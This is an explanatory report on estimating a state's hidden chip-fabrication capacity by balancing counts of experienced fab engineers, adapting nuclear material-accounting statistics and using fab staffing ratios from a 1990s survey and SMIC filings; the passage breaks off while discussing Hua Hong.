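# Counting Chip Engineers to Limit a State's Undeclared Fabrication Capacity

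## Why engineers might reveal a hidden chip factory

Engineer counting is a possible way to check whether a state is making computer chips in a factory it has not reported. Inspectors would estimate how many people in the country have enough experience to run advanced chip production, subtract those who work in reported factories or other known jobs, and see whether enough remain to staff a secret factory. The idea is part of a wider discussion of international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). The most capable AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, and most agreements that researchers have drafted depend on knowing where those chips are.

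A secret factory would undermine such an agreement for as long as it ran. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. According to the paper, the search for hidden chips need only happen once, at the start, provided that no new chips escape monitoring. An undeclared factory would break that condition by supplying new chips year after year, which its owner could spread over sites too small to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately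 hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The factory may be easier to find than the data centres it supplies, partly because it needs a kind of worker that data centres do not.

### What a fab does

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Machines coat a wafer with a film, add a light-sensitive layer, and project a pattern onto it through a stencil-like plate called a mask. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, clean the surface and polish it flat. Each pass leaves one patterned layer, or mask layer, and the cycle repeats until the transistors and their wiring are complete. An advanced processor needs many more mask layers than an older chip, and its wafers may go through a thousand steps or more and spend around three months in the fab.

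Errors compound over that many steps. If each of 1,000 steps went right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruined a chip, only 37 per cent of the chips would work. At 99.99 per cent per step, the figure would be 90 per cent. Real defects are less regular than this, but compounding is why fabs put so much effort into yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. It is also why buying the right machines is not enough to give a state a working fab.

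A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins processing each month. Newer fabs mostly use 12-inch wafers and many older ones use 8-inch wafers, so comparisons need a common unit. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so a 12-inch wafer has (12/8)² = 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer. A fab that starts 45,000 8-inch wafers a month therefore has a capacity of 20,000 in 12-inch equivalent. This unit measures only the area of silicon, so a fab making AI processors at a poor yield could have the same measured capacity as one making simple washing machine controllers with very few defects.

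### Who works there

Process engineers each look after a group of production steps, such as etching or lithography (the projection of the pattern). They set the recipe for a step, meaning its temperature, pressure, gas flow and duration, and correct it when measurements start to drift. Equipment engineers keep the machines able to run those recipes. They plan maintenance, work out why one machine gives slightly different results from another of the same model, and deal with the machines' manufacturers.

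Yield engineers trace chip failures to a step or a machine by comparing defect maps and electrical tests with each wafer's history, which can take weeks. Technicians work in shifts, replacing parts, cleaning chambers, running test wafers and responding to alarms. Operators load, move and track wafers, but few remain in modern 12-inch fabs, where automated vehicles on overhead rails carry most wafers.

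Counting operators is of little use because a state can train new ones fairly quickly, and their number depends heavily on how much of the fab is automated. Technicians take longer to train. The three groups of engineers are the most likely bottleneck, because they can learn much of what they know only by working on a production line.

A degree in physics, chemistry or electrical engineering teaches a newcomer the principles, but companies guard their recipes as trade secrets, and much of an engineer's skill is knowing how particular machines go wrong. An engineer who changes an early step may wait nearly three months to learn whether the finished chips work, and so sees perhaps four complete cycles a year. Fabs shorten the wait with test wafers that go through only part of the process, but these cannot show how a change interacts with all the later steps. Specialists in one area also cannot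 replace those in another, so a team with plenty of etching experience but nobody who knows lithography cannot run a fab.

All this limits how fast the number of experienced people can grow. Someone can only get five years of experience in advanced production by working for five years in a fab that does it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20 worldwide. A state's specialist pool is everyone in the country with enough fab experience to run advanced production, wherever they now work. Most of these people therefore gained their experience at fabs that outsiders already know about, which is the main reason to think the pool can be counted. Exceptions include people who learned the trade abroad and came home. A secret fab could also train its own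 recruits, though it would need experienced staff to teach them and the training would take years.

### From a headcount to a ceiling

The whole argument fits on one line:

specialist pool − staff of declared fabs − other known work = unaccounted specialists

A declared fab is one that the state has reported under the agreement. The staff counted are specialists, not operators or office workers. "Other known work" covers specialists at equipment makers, research institutes, universities and anywhere else that inspectors can confirm. As a made-up example, suppose a state has 50,000 specialists, of whom 42,000 work in declared fabs and 5,000 in other known jobs. That leaves 3,000 unaccounted for. If the smallest fab worth hiding needs 1,500 specialists, the state can properly staff at most two hidden fabs.

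Those 3,000 people limit how much hidden capacity the state could have, but they are not evidence that it has any. Some of them will have retired, emigrated or taken jobs at software companies, and survey errors may have inflated the count. If the remainder is small, inspectors can rule out a large hidden fab without tracing every engineer. If it is large, this check cannot rule one out, and inspectors would need another kind of evidence before accusing anybody.

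Even the ceiling holds only if the errors do not all push it too low. The remainder will be too small if inspectors undercount the pool, or if a declared fab pads its headcount by listing people who do not work there. A state hiding a fab would try to cause both errors, so that inspectors calculate a ceiling below the true one. The ceiling would also be too low if the hidden fab needed fewer engineers than a normal one, for instance because software had taken over part of their work.

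### Hidden fabs in proposals for AI agreements

Existing proposals search for hidden fabs mostly through buildings, machines and materials. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) offers three methods for detecting undeclared fabs. States would use satellites and their other intelligence tools to look for construction. Monitors would track fab suppliers' sales, looking for machines or materials that no declared fab had bought. Inspectors would then settle suspicions about a particular site by visiting it, which is called a challenge inspection. Baker adds interviews and tips from insiders as a general supplement, but does not suggest counting staff.

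*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, including remote sensing, customs data, whistleblowers and fab inspections. It also lists ways to evade the methods that need no access to the suspected state. One is to make chips at home to avoid customs records, which is the case in which a hidden fab matters. If the state also builds its own production machines, those records will contain very little. Another is to guard against whistleblowers through secrecy and a small organisation. Staying small is harder for a fab than for most secret projects, because a fab can cut its staff only so far before its yield collapses.

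Inspectors also need a reason to suspect a site, and the nuclear record suggests that they seldom find one without help. Baker counts four states in which the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers that followed the Gulf War. Inspectors could not use a count of engineers to locate a fab, but they might use it to judge whether a search was worthwhile and how large a fab to look for.

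Most of this literature treats a hidden fab as unlikely. Scher and Thiergart judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that regulation and whistleblower programmes together may be enough to detect one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in the notes to a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They point to how few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest layers. Koopmanschap and Barten go further, arguing that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret.

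The argument is good against a state that would have to copy the foreign supply chain from scratch. It is weaker against one that already has fabs, trained engineers and a domestic equipment industry, and would settle for older chips at a poor yield. Scher and colleagues partly concede this, noting that China's emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Their treaty would make the problem somewhat worse because it bans research into better chips and manufacturing methods. If the best chips stop improving, a hidden fab with an older process no longer falls further behind each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as violations require less computing power, but they think hidden data centres will become the more pressing problem first.

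In these proposals, people matter mainly as possible informants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which depend on personnel: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. All three rely on the difficulty of keeping a large group quiet. To show how large such groups are, Baker and colleagues count the contributors whom AI companies list for their models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. They call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and they warn that automation could reduce the number of people a violator needs. Their main scheme targets AI development and hidden data centres and does not cover fabs.

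Unlike whistleblowing, counting engineers does not require any of them to talk. An engineer who is entirely loyal to the secret project still has to leave a previous job, and someone at the old fab has to take over the work. But counting can fail if the records of these changes are false.

Two proposals come closer to the idea. In one, Scher and Thiergart include an entry on tracking the "hundreds to thousands" of experts able to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. They argue that state-of-the-art chip production would be very hard to build without such people, and that various measures could confirm that these experts are not working on a covert project. They do not say what the measures would be or how anyone would establish how many such experts there are.

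Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the employment of researchers in restricted fields. They cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. For the chip industry, they estimate about a million employees at the relevant hardware companies, far more than Scher and Thiergart's "hundreds to thousands", but add that core technical staff are probably a small part of that number. The million is rounded up from a total of 896,000 across ten companies, which is a poor starting point for counting fab engineers. Samsung and Huawei account for 471,000 of the total, and both sell many products besides chips. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no fabs, while ASML builds machines. SMIC, with 20,000 employees, is the only Chinese company on the list whose main business is running fabs. The two estimates differ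 by a factor of about a thousand, almost entirely because of whom they include.

Scher and colleagues understandably hesitate over the cost of monitoring a million people. They say that states could extend monitoring to semiconductor engineers if they were willing to pay for it, but suggest monitoring manufacturing companies instead because it would be cheaper. They reason that the industry's many dependencies would stop a small group of rogue individuals from building a fab. They are probably right about rogue individuals, but a government that wanted a hidden fab could instruct a declared company to lend it staff. Monitoring companies would catch this only if somebody compared the company's headcount with what its fabs need. That comparison requires totals by occupation and some way of checking them, but not a file on every engineer.

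Koopmanschap and Barten show how little attention personnel have received overall. They sort the measures in eight proposals into categories, and only two proposals, both with Aaron Scher as first author, include "researcher employment monitoring". Five include whistleblower protections. No category is specific to fab engineers, although the entry for Scher and Thiergart names fabrication experts. Three proposals include fab inspections, but these are listed as a way to keep new chips inside the system, so they concern plants whose location is already known.

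No headcount balance for fabs has been found in the preprint literature, where many of these proposals appear. A government agency or a consultancy may have made one without releasing it.

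## The accounting method taken from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors already use this kind of balance to track uranium and plutonium. The operator of a civilian nuclear plant keeps records of its material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find in the plant. If the plant holds less than the amount recorded, someone may have taken the difference to make a bomb. Inspectors know from decades of practice how large a loss the method can miss, and the same arithmetic applies to counting engineers.

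### How inspectors close a balance

The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022) requires that the operator be able to determine how much material crosses an area's boundary in each transfer, and how much is inside the area whenever the account requires it.

Each account runs from one stocktaking to the next, usually for a year. The operator measures everything in the area to get the opening stock, then adds each receipt and subtracts each shipment. At the end it measures everything again. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the gap between the books and the second measurement:

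MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Receipts here include every increase, such as plutonium produced in a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as waste and radioactive decay. Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg. According to its books, it should then hold 520 kg. If the total at the second stocktaking is 514 kg, the MUF is 6 kg.

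Whether 6 kg is alarming depends on the plant. In a store of fuel assemblies with serial numbers, MUF should be zero, and any other figure means somebody has made a mistake or taken something. Plants that handle powders and liquids almost never reach zero, because their instruments are slightly off and some material leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Some also sticks to the inside of pipes and filters, where it can stay until somebody dismantles the equipment. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant measured more plutonium than its records show.

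Inspectors measure a random sample of containers themselves because a thief can hide a loss in two ways. The thief can keep accurate books and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Or the thief can keep listing the missing material in the books. The books then balance, so an inspector can detect the theft only by measuring a container that holds less than its recorded amount.

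### How much, how soon and how surely

The agency's yardstick for a loss that matters is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and this governs how quickly inspectors should notice a loss. The table combines the IAEA's quantities and conversion times with the detection goals that appear in Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

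| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium of lower enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

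The agency may relax these times for a state if it has concluded that the state has nothing undeclared. A chip agreement would need its own significant quantity, meaning an amount of hidden chip output that matters, and the number of engineers needed to produce it.

Inspectors also have to choose a detection probability, the chance that they raise an alarm when someone has diverted material, and a false-alarm probability, the chance that they raise one when nobody has. Lyman reports that an advisory group to the IAEA settled in the 1970s on 90 to 95 per cent detection with 5 per cent false alarms. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) still uses similar targets, with 5 per cent false alarms and 10 per cent missed diversions. The IAEA gives a stricter 1 per cent as an example of an acceptable false-alarm rate.

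These two probabilities and the measurement error determine the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect. The standard error of MUF, σ, is the typical size of the gap that measurement errors alone would produce. If those errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and nothing is missing, MUF averages zero and exceeds 1.645σ in 5 per cent of balances. Inspectors who accept 5 per cent false alarms therefore set the alarm threshold at 1.645σ.

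Now suppose that someone has removed an amount M. MUF then averages M instead of zero. If M were exactly 1.645σ, random error would push the result below the alarm line half the time, and inspectors would miss half of such thefts. A normal variable falls more than 1.282σ below its average only 10 per cent of the time, so for 90 per cent detection M must lie 1.282σ above the alarm line:

smallest detectable M = (1.645 + 1.282)σ ≈ 2.93σ

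Raising the detection probability to 95 per cent replaces 1.282 with a second 1.645 and gives 3.29σ. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent, with 90 per cent detection, gives 3.61σ. Neither choice changes the result by much, so it depends mostly on σ.

### Why large plants defeat the method

Plutonium reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. The IAEA expects them to account for this plutonium with a standard error of 1 per cent. If 100 kg of plutonium passes through a small plant in a year, the standard error is 1 kg and inspectors can reliably detect the loss of 2.93 kg, well below a significant quantity. But the error grows with the amount of plutonium a plant processes, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

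Lyman recounts that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the 3.29σ formula to Rokkasho, a Japanese reprocessing plant with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller found that annual accounting could reliably reveal a loss only if it exceeded 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. That implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg a year and a standard error of about 75 kg. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the threshold is still about 219 kg. To detect the loss of a single significant quantity, the plant would need a standard error below 0.04 per cent, some 27 times better than the agency's standard.

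For a time the agency accepted a looser target based on what its instruments could detect, but that target was no longer in its criteria by 1991. Lyman suggests that dropping it may have hidden how poorly the method performed. The 1 per cent standard dates from the 1970s and has not changed. Lyman reads this as a sign of little progress, though a standard that old may understate what the best plants can now do.

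Lyman describes a Japanese plutonium fuel plant where MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder was sticking inside the equipment. The operator's system for measuring this residue was accurate only to about 15 per cent, so the agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing it. In 1996 it announced a MUF of less than 10 kg, which could still have been more than one significant quantity.

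At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The plant's accounting staff found the first sign of the leak, before the people watching the safety instruments did. Neither case involved a known theft. In both, a gap that should have prompted urgent questions either had an ordinary explanation or went unnoticed. Inspectors who see many such gaps may become slow to suspect the next one.

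The obvious remedy is to account for material more often, so that less passes through the plant in each period. Miller calculated that weekly stocktaking could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity at a large plant, but a full stocktaking requires a shutdown and takes about a week. Near-real-time accounting avoids the shutdown by estimating what is inside the equipment while it runs. Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley thought it might allow large plants to meet the agency's goals (*The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*, 1979). The IAEA Bulletin (1990) presented it as one way to deal with automation, which was putting material out of inspectors' reach. Thorp's operator had described its near-real-time system as fully operational four years before staff discovered the leak.

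The agency therefore added measures that do not depend on weighing anything. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) describes the two main ones. Containment relies on seals that show whether someone has opened a container or altered a process control, and surveillance relies mostly on cameras. Rokkasho uses both extensively. Ehinger and Johnson's *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009) explains that planners there had always recognised that measurements alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity. Planning began in 1987, before Miller's paper, so the paper did not prompt it.

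The plant ended up with more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. Some monitor the spent fuel as it enters, and others track the waste as it leaves. Inspectors also check the material in process about every ten days. All this was expensive, and Ehinger and Johnson still consider well-trained on-site inspectors the most valuable resource. Outside critics remained unconvinced. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), a press release from the University of Texas at Austin, announced a study that found the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time.

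### The same account for engineers

A nuclear material balance covers one plant or part of one. It can reveal material that leaves a declared site, but it cannot detect a secret site with its own supply. Baker notes that an earlier version of the safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. An account of engineers would reduce this weakness by covering the whole state.

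| Nuclear account | Engineer account |
|---|---|
| Balance area | The whole state |
| Opening stock | Specialist pool at the start of the year |
| Receipts | Graduates who now have enough experience, returnees from abroad, people retrained from related work |
| Shipments | Retirements and deaths, emigration, career changes |
| Closing stock | Specialists whom inspectors can place in declared fabs or other known work |
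| Material unaccounted for | Unaccounted specialists |

Written out, the engineer balance is:

unaccounted specialists = (opening pool + graduates + returnees + retrained − retirements − emigrants − career changers) − (staff of declared fabs + other known work)

Graduates enter the account only when they have enough experience, several years after finishing their degrees. Inspectors have to apply the same experience threshold to every term in the balance. If the pool includes anyone with three years in a fab but the declared headcount includes only those with five, engineers with three or four years' experience will appear to be missing even though they work at declared fabs.

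Inspectors have to estimate the opening pool of engineers from sources such as past graduates and past employment, rather than from their list of located people, so that it includes anyone already hidden. At a nuclear plant, each year's closing stock becomes the next year's opening stock, so material that nobody could find drops out of the new account. If inspectors did the same with engineers, they would begin each year with only the people they had already located and would never count the staff of an existing hidden fab.

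A state could cheat most easily when recording who has left the workforce. The IAEA warns of "MUF tuners", entries for waste and other losses that an operator could adjust until the balance looked normal if nobody verified them. Retirement, emigration and career change offer a state the same opportunity. It could record 2,000 engineers as having retired early when they had moved to a secret site, and the account would still balance. Accurate records would not fully solve this, since an engineer who did retire can return to work the following year.

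### An invented example

Each term in the balance has its own error. If the errors are independent of one another, their squares add:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₉²

Uncertainties add even for terms that inspectors subtract, because an error in the number of retirements distorts the result as much as an equal error in the number of graduates. The figures below are invented.

| Term | People | Standard error |
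|---|---:|---:|
| Opening pool | 190,000 | 5,000 |
| Plus graduates with enough experience | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| Plus returnees | 1,500 | 500 |
| Plus retrained | 2,500 | 500 |
| Minus retirements | 3,000 | 500 |
| Minus emigrants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Minus career changers | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| **Current pool** | **200,000** | **5,600** |
| Minus staff of declared fabs | 150,000 | 1,000 |
| Minus other known work | 45,000 | 2,000 |
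| **Unaccounted specialists** | **5,000** | **6,000** |

The standard error of the whole balance is 6,000 people, or 3 per cent of the current pool. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, inspectors would raise an alarm only if more than about 9,900 specialists were unaccounted for, so a gap of 5,000 would not trigger one. They would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting concealment only if the state hid at least 2.93 × 6,000, or about 17,600 people. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, that number rises to about 21,600.

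Inspectors could also use the balance to set a ceiling on the number of missing specialists, as in the simple example in the previous section. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the remainder gives about 14,900, so they could say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than that were missing. If 1,500 specialists were enough for the smallest fab worth hiding, the state could staff nine such fabs and still be consistent with the count.

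Reliably detecting 2,000 hidden specialists would require a standard error of 2,000 ÷ 2.93, or about 683 people, which is 0.34 per cent of the pool. In this example, the opening pool alone has a standard error of 5,000, about seven times that. Even if every other term were known exactly, the smallest detectable number would be about 14,600, so improving the other figures first would achieve little.

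Errors that move together complicate the sum. Each pair of related terms adds a further amount to the variance:

σ² = Σσᵢ² + 2Σsᵢsⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The second sum includes each pair of terms once. ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is +1 for a term that inspectors add and −1 for one that they subtract. Correlation sometimes lowers the standard error. If inspectors take both the opening pool and other known work from an employment register that wrongly classes some technicians as engineers, both figures will be too high, and part of the error cancels when inspectors subtract one from the other. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 6,000 to about 5,100.

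Correlation between errors can also increase the standard error. A register that is slow to remove people who have left the industry will overstate the opening pool and understate career changes, and both mistakes make the remainder too large. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard error rises to about 6,800. Inspectors who assumed the errors were independent would overestimate the accuracy of their count.

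The IAEA separates random error, which shrinks as inspectors average more measurements, from systematic error, which does not. If one method overcounts the pool by 10,000 every year, repeating the count will not remove the error. But the remainder will be too high by the same amount each year, so inspectors could watch for a sudden change instead of relying on the level. A state could avoid a sudden change by moving people a few at a time, and a fab that was already running when the counts began would not show up as a change.

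Frequent counts would also help less than they do at a nuclear plant. At Rokkasho, most of the error comes from material flowing through, so a shorter period between counts means a smaller error. Engineers mostly stay in the workforce, so a monthly count would include almost the same 200,000 people as an annual one and have almost the same error.

Inspectors might instead count a single speciality. Suppose 5,000 of the 200,000 specialists work in lithography. A hidden fab that took 1 per cent of all specialists would take about 50 lithography specialists, and inspectors would still have to keep their error near 0.34 per cent to notice the loss. Counting one speciality helps only if inspectors can count the smaller group more accurately, for instance because it is small enough to list by name.

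### Where engineers differ from plutonium

An account of experienced engineers would miss the new ones they train. A state might move 500 experienced engineers to a hidden fab and have them train 1,500 recruits, who would never appear in the account. Nuclear accounts also have to allow for new material, since reactors produce plutonium, but inspectors can estimate how much from the power a reactor has generated. They have no comparable way to estimate how many engineers a state has trained, though training does take years.

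Working hours can also change. If staff in declared fabs worked 50 hours a week instead of 40, 120,000 people could supply the same total hours as 150,000 did before. The other 30,000 could leave without any obvious loss of output, although tired staff make more mistakes. The balance would still show their departure if the fabs reported it. But if the fabs kept them on their staff lists, inspectors who checked the headcount against wafer output would see nothing wrong. The hidden fab could also run long shifts and so need fewer people than an equivalent declared fab.

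Engineers are less interchangeable than plutonium. The IAEA applies the same significant quantity, 8 kg, to nearly all plutonium, but a few dozen engineers who have brought a new process into production may be more useful to a secret project than a thousand who have only kept one running. A state would presumably move the most useful engineers. Inspectors could give engineers with that experience more weight in the count, but they would have to defend the weights to a state with good reason to dispute them.

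Inspectors also cannot calibrate the count. Nuclear laboratories test their instruments on reference samples of known composition, so they know roughly how large their errors are. A survey of engineers has no reference sample, so its standard error is partly a guess. Suppose inspectors in the invented example believe the standard error is 6,000 when it is really 9,000. Their false-alarm rate is then about 14 per cent instead of 5, and their chance of detecting 17,600 hidden people drops from 90 to about 80 per cent. They could test their methods by counting everyone at one declared fab in person, but this would tell them little about errors elsewhere in the country.

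False alarms would also do more harm. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, ten independent annual balances have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one, and each would imply that a government was running a secret chip factory. Lyman argues that the nuclear agency should accept more false alarms because a missed bomb is much worse. That argument is weaker when counting engineers, because an alarm would lead to a search for a building that may not exist.

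Accounting for engineers is easier than accounting for plutonium in that inspectors would have more time to detect a diversion. A state could turn stolen plutonium metal into bomb parts within ten days, whereas a new fab takes years to build and then months to finish its first wafers, so an annual balance would be frequent enough.

Engineers are easier to tell apart than grams of plutonium, because each has a degree, former employers and colleagues who remember where they went. In nuclear terms, they resemble numbered fuel assemblies more than powder, so a complete register of specialists would have no statistical error. Each person unaccounted for would be a particular individual whom inspectors could look for. A survey cannot identify the missing people, because the 5,000 unaccounted specialists in the example are only the difference between several estimates.

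Names make false lists especially easy to catch. The IAEA calculates how many items inspectors must check to have a given chance of finding at least one false entry:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items on the list, D the number of false ones and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. Suppose the declared fabs list 150,000 specialists, 2,000 of whom actually work at a hidden site. Inspectors need to check only 173 names at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. That is far easier than cutting a survey's error to 0.34 per cent.

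The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a false entry when they check it. Some real employees will be on leave or on the night shift, so a single absence would prove little. A state with a day's warning could also bring people back to be counted. Inspectors would have to arrive unannounced and ask questions that only someone who did the job could answer.

Sampling also misses anyone who is not on a list. A state that planned far enough ahead could keep its hidden engineers off its registers from the start. Inspectors would then have to look for them in records the state did not control, such as foreign universities' graduation lists or the files of foreign companies where they had worked.

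## Factory benchmarks for staff per wafer

The engineer balance gives a number of people, whereas an agreement on AI hardware would limit chips. Inspectors would convert one into the other with a staffing ratio, the number of people a fab employs for every 1,000 wafers it starts each month, in 12-inch equivalent. A group of 2,000 unaccounted-for fab workers could run 40,000 wafers a month if the ratio is 50, but only 20,000 if it is 100. Inspectors would also apply the ratio to declared fabs, to check whether a fab lists more people than its production requires.

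The method comes from a survey of fabs in the 1990s, and the current numbers come from what chipmakers tell their shareholders. Neither source gives the number inspectors would most want, which is how many process, equipment and yield engineers work in a fab that makes advanced processors.

### The Berkeley survey

For *Benchmarking Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996), Robert Leachman and David Hodges of the University of California, Berkeley, compared 28 fabs between 1992 and 1995, using questionnaires and site visits. To compare labour at fabs that made different chips, they counted mask layers, since a wafer with 20 layers goes through the production cycle about twice as many times as one with ten. A fab that finishes 1,000 wafers a day with 20 layers each completes 20,000 layers. If it employs 800 people, its labour productivity is 25 layers per employee per day.

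Labour productivity is bound to vary between fabs, so an estimate needs a range. An illustrative range is 50 layers completed per employee per day for a very productive fab, 25 for a typical one and 15 for a poor one. A small fab would probably fall in the lower part of this range, because some jobs need a full crew however few wafers the fab processes.

Turning the measure round gives a formula for the staff of any fab:

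staff = wafers per day × mask layers ÷ layers per employee per day

A fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with 60 mask layers, averages about 333 wafers and 20,000 layers a day. It would need about 400 people at the highest assumed productivity, 800 at the typical one and 1,330 at the lowest. If the wafers are 12-inch, these are staffing ratios of 40, 80 and 133 people per 1,000 monthly wafer starts.

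The survey is old, and its fabs used wafers of 8 inches or smaller, many of which staff still carried from machine to machine. The fabs' chips also had far fewer than 60 layers, so the example applies the formula well outside the range the survey covered. The formula assumes that twice as many layers need twice as many people. That is roughly true of the engineers and technicians who look after the machines, because more layers require more machines. It is less true of safety officers, production planners and the people who run the air and water systems, so the formula may overstate the staff of an advanced fab.

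Staff per wafer also depends on what a fab makes. Memory fabs make a few products in enormous numbers, while a foundry (a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs) has to switch between hundreds. A hidden fab that made a single AI processor would be closer to a memory fab in this respect, but it would probably be small, which would raise its staff per wafer.

### A current ratio from SMIC

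Company filings provide a more recent check. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports that China's largest foundry had 19,952 employees at the end of 2025 and that its capacity had passed 1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month. Dividing 1 million by 2.25 gives about 444,000 12-inch-equivalent wafers a month, which implies a staffing ratio of about 45. The true ratio is a little lower because capacity was above 1 million.

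The same filing supports higher ratios. SMIC made 10.13 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers during the year, or 375,000 a month in 12-inch equivalent, which gives 53 employees per 1,000 wafers a month. It also reports using 93.5 per cent of its capacity, which implies an average capacity of about 401,000 a month and a ratio of 50. This average is lower than the stated capacity, perhaps because SMIC was adding machines all year or because it calculates utilisation differently.

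| Measure of SMIC's size | 12-inch equivalent per month | All staff per 1,000 | Operation and production staff per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated capacity | 444,000 | 45 | 36 |
| Average capacity implied by output | 401,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Wafers made | 375,000 | 53 | 43 |

The choice of measure matters more when production changes. SMIC reported 2,330 research staff in 2024, or 12.1 per cent of all employees, which implies a workforce of about 19,260. By the end of 2025 the workforce had grown by less than 4 per cent, while the number of wafers made rose by 19.7 per cent, so staff per 1,000 wafers made fell from about 61 to 53 in a year.

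Inspectors who applied the 2024 ratio to the 2025 output would have expected about 23,000 employees and found 3,100 fewer. A more worrying error would arise if output fell back to its 2024 level and SMIC kept all its staff. Inspectors using the 2025 ratio would then find about 3,300 more people than they expected, and they might reasonably suspect a padded headcount when the company had only had a bad year.

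Most of the change came from machines being used more. SMIC used 85.5 per cent of its capacity in 2024, and a machine needs an engineer to look after it whether or not it is fully loaded. The ratio fell only from about 53 to 50 when measured against the average capacity implied by output, and inspectors relying on the older figure would have been wrong by about 1,100 people instead of 3,100. Inspectors should therefore measure staff against capacity where they can. Even then, the error is more than 5 per cent at one company after one year, without any deception.

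SMIC's figures also allow a rough test of the assumed productivities. About 77 per cent of SMIC's wafer revenue comes from 12-inch wafers. If the same is true of its silicon area, the company processes about 15,900 actual wafers a day, of both sizes. Its average number of mask layers is not public, but 30 to 40 is a fair guess for a company that makes mostly older kinds of chip. On that guess, SMIC completes 24 to 32 layers per employee per day, or 30 to 39 per operation and production employee.

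The assumed typical value of 25 is within the first range and slightly below the second, so it gives a plausible estimate of a foundry's staff. The test is weak because SMIC's result depends on the guessed number of layers.

### Hua Hong and the missing denominator

The calculation is much weaker for Hua Hong, a foundry with fabs in Shanghai and Wuxi that concentrates on older processes, mainly because it is hard to find a capacity figure to divide its workforce by. Morningstar's investor page *Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor Ltd* gives a workforce of more than 7,700 in June 2026 and, elsewhere, 7,628, but this difference is trivial.

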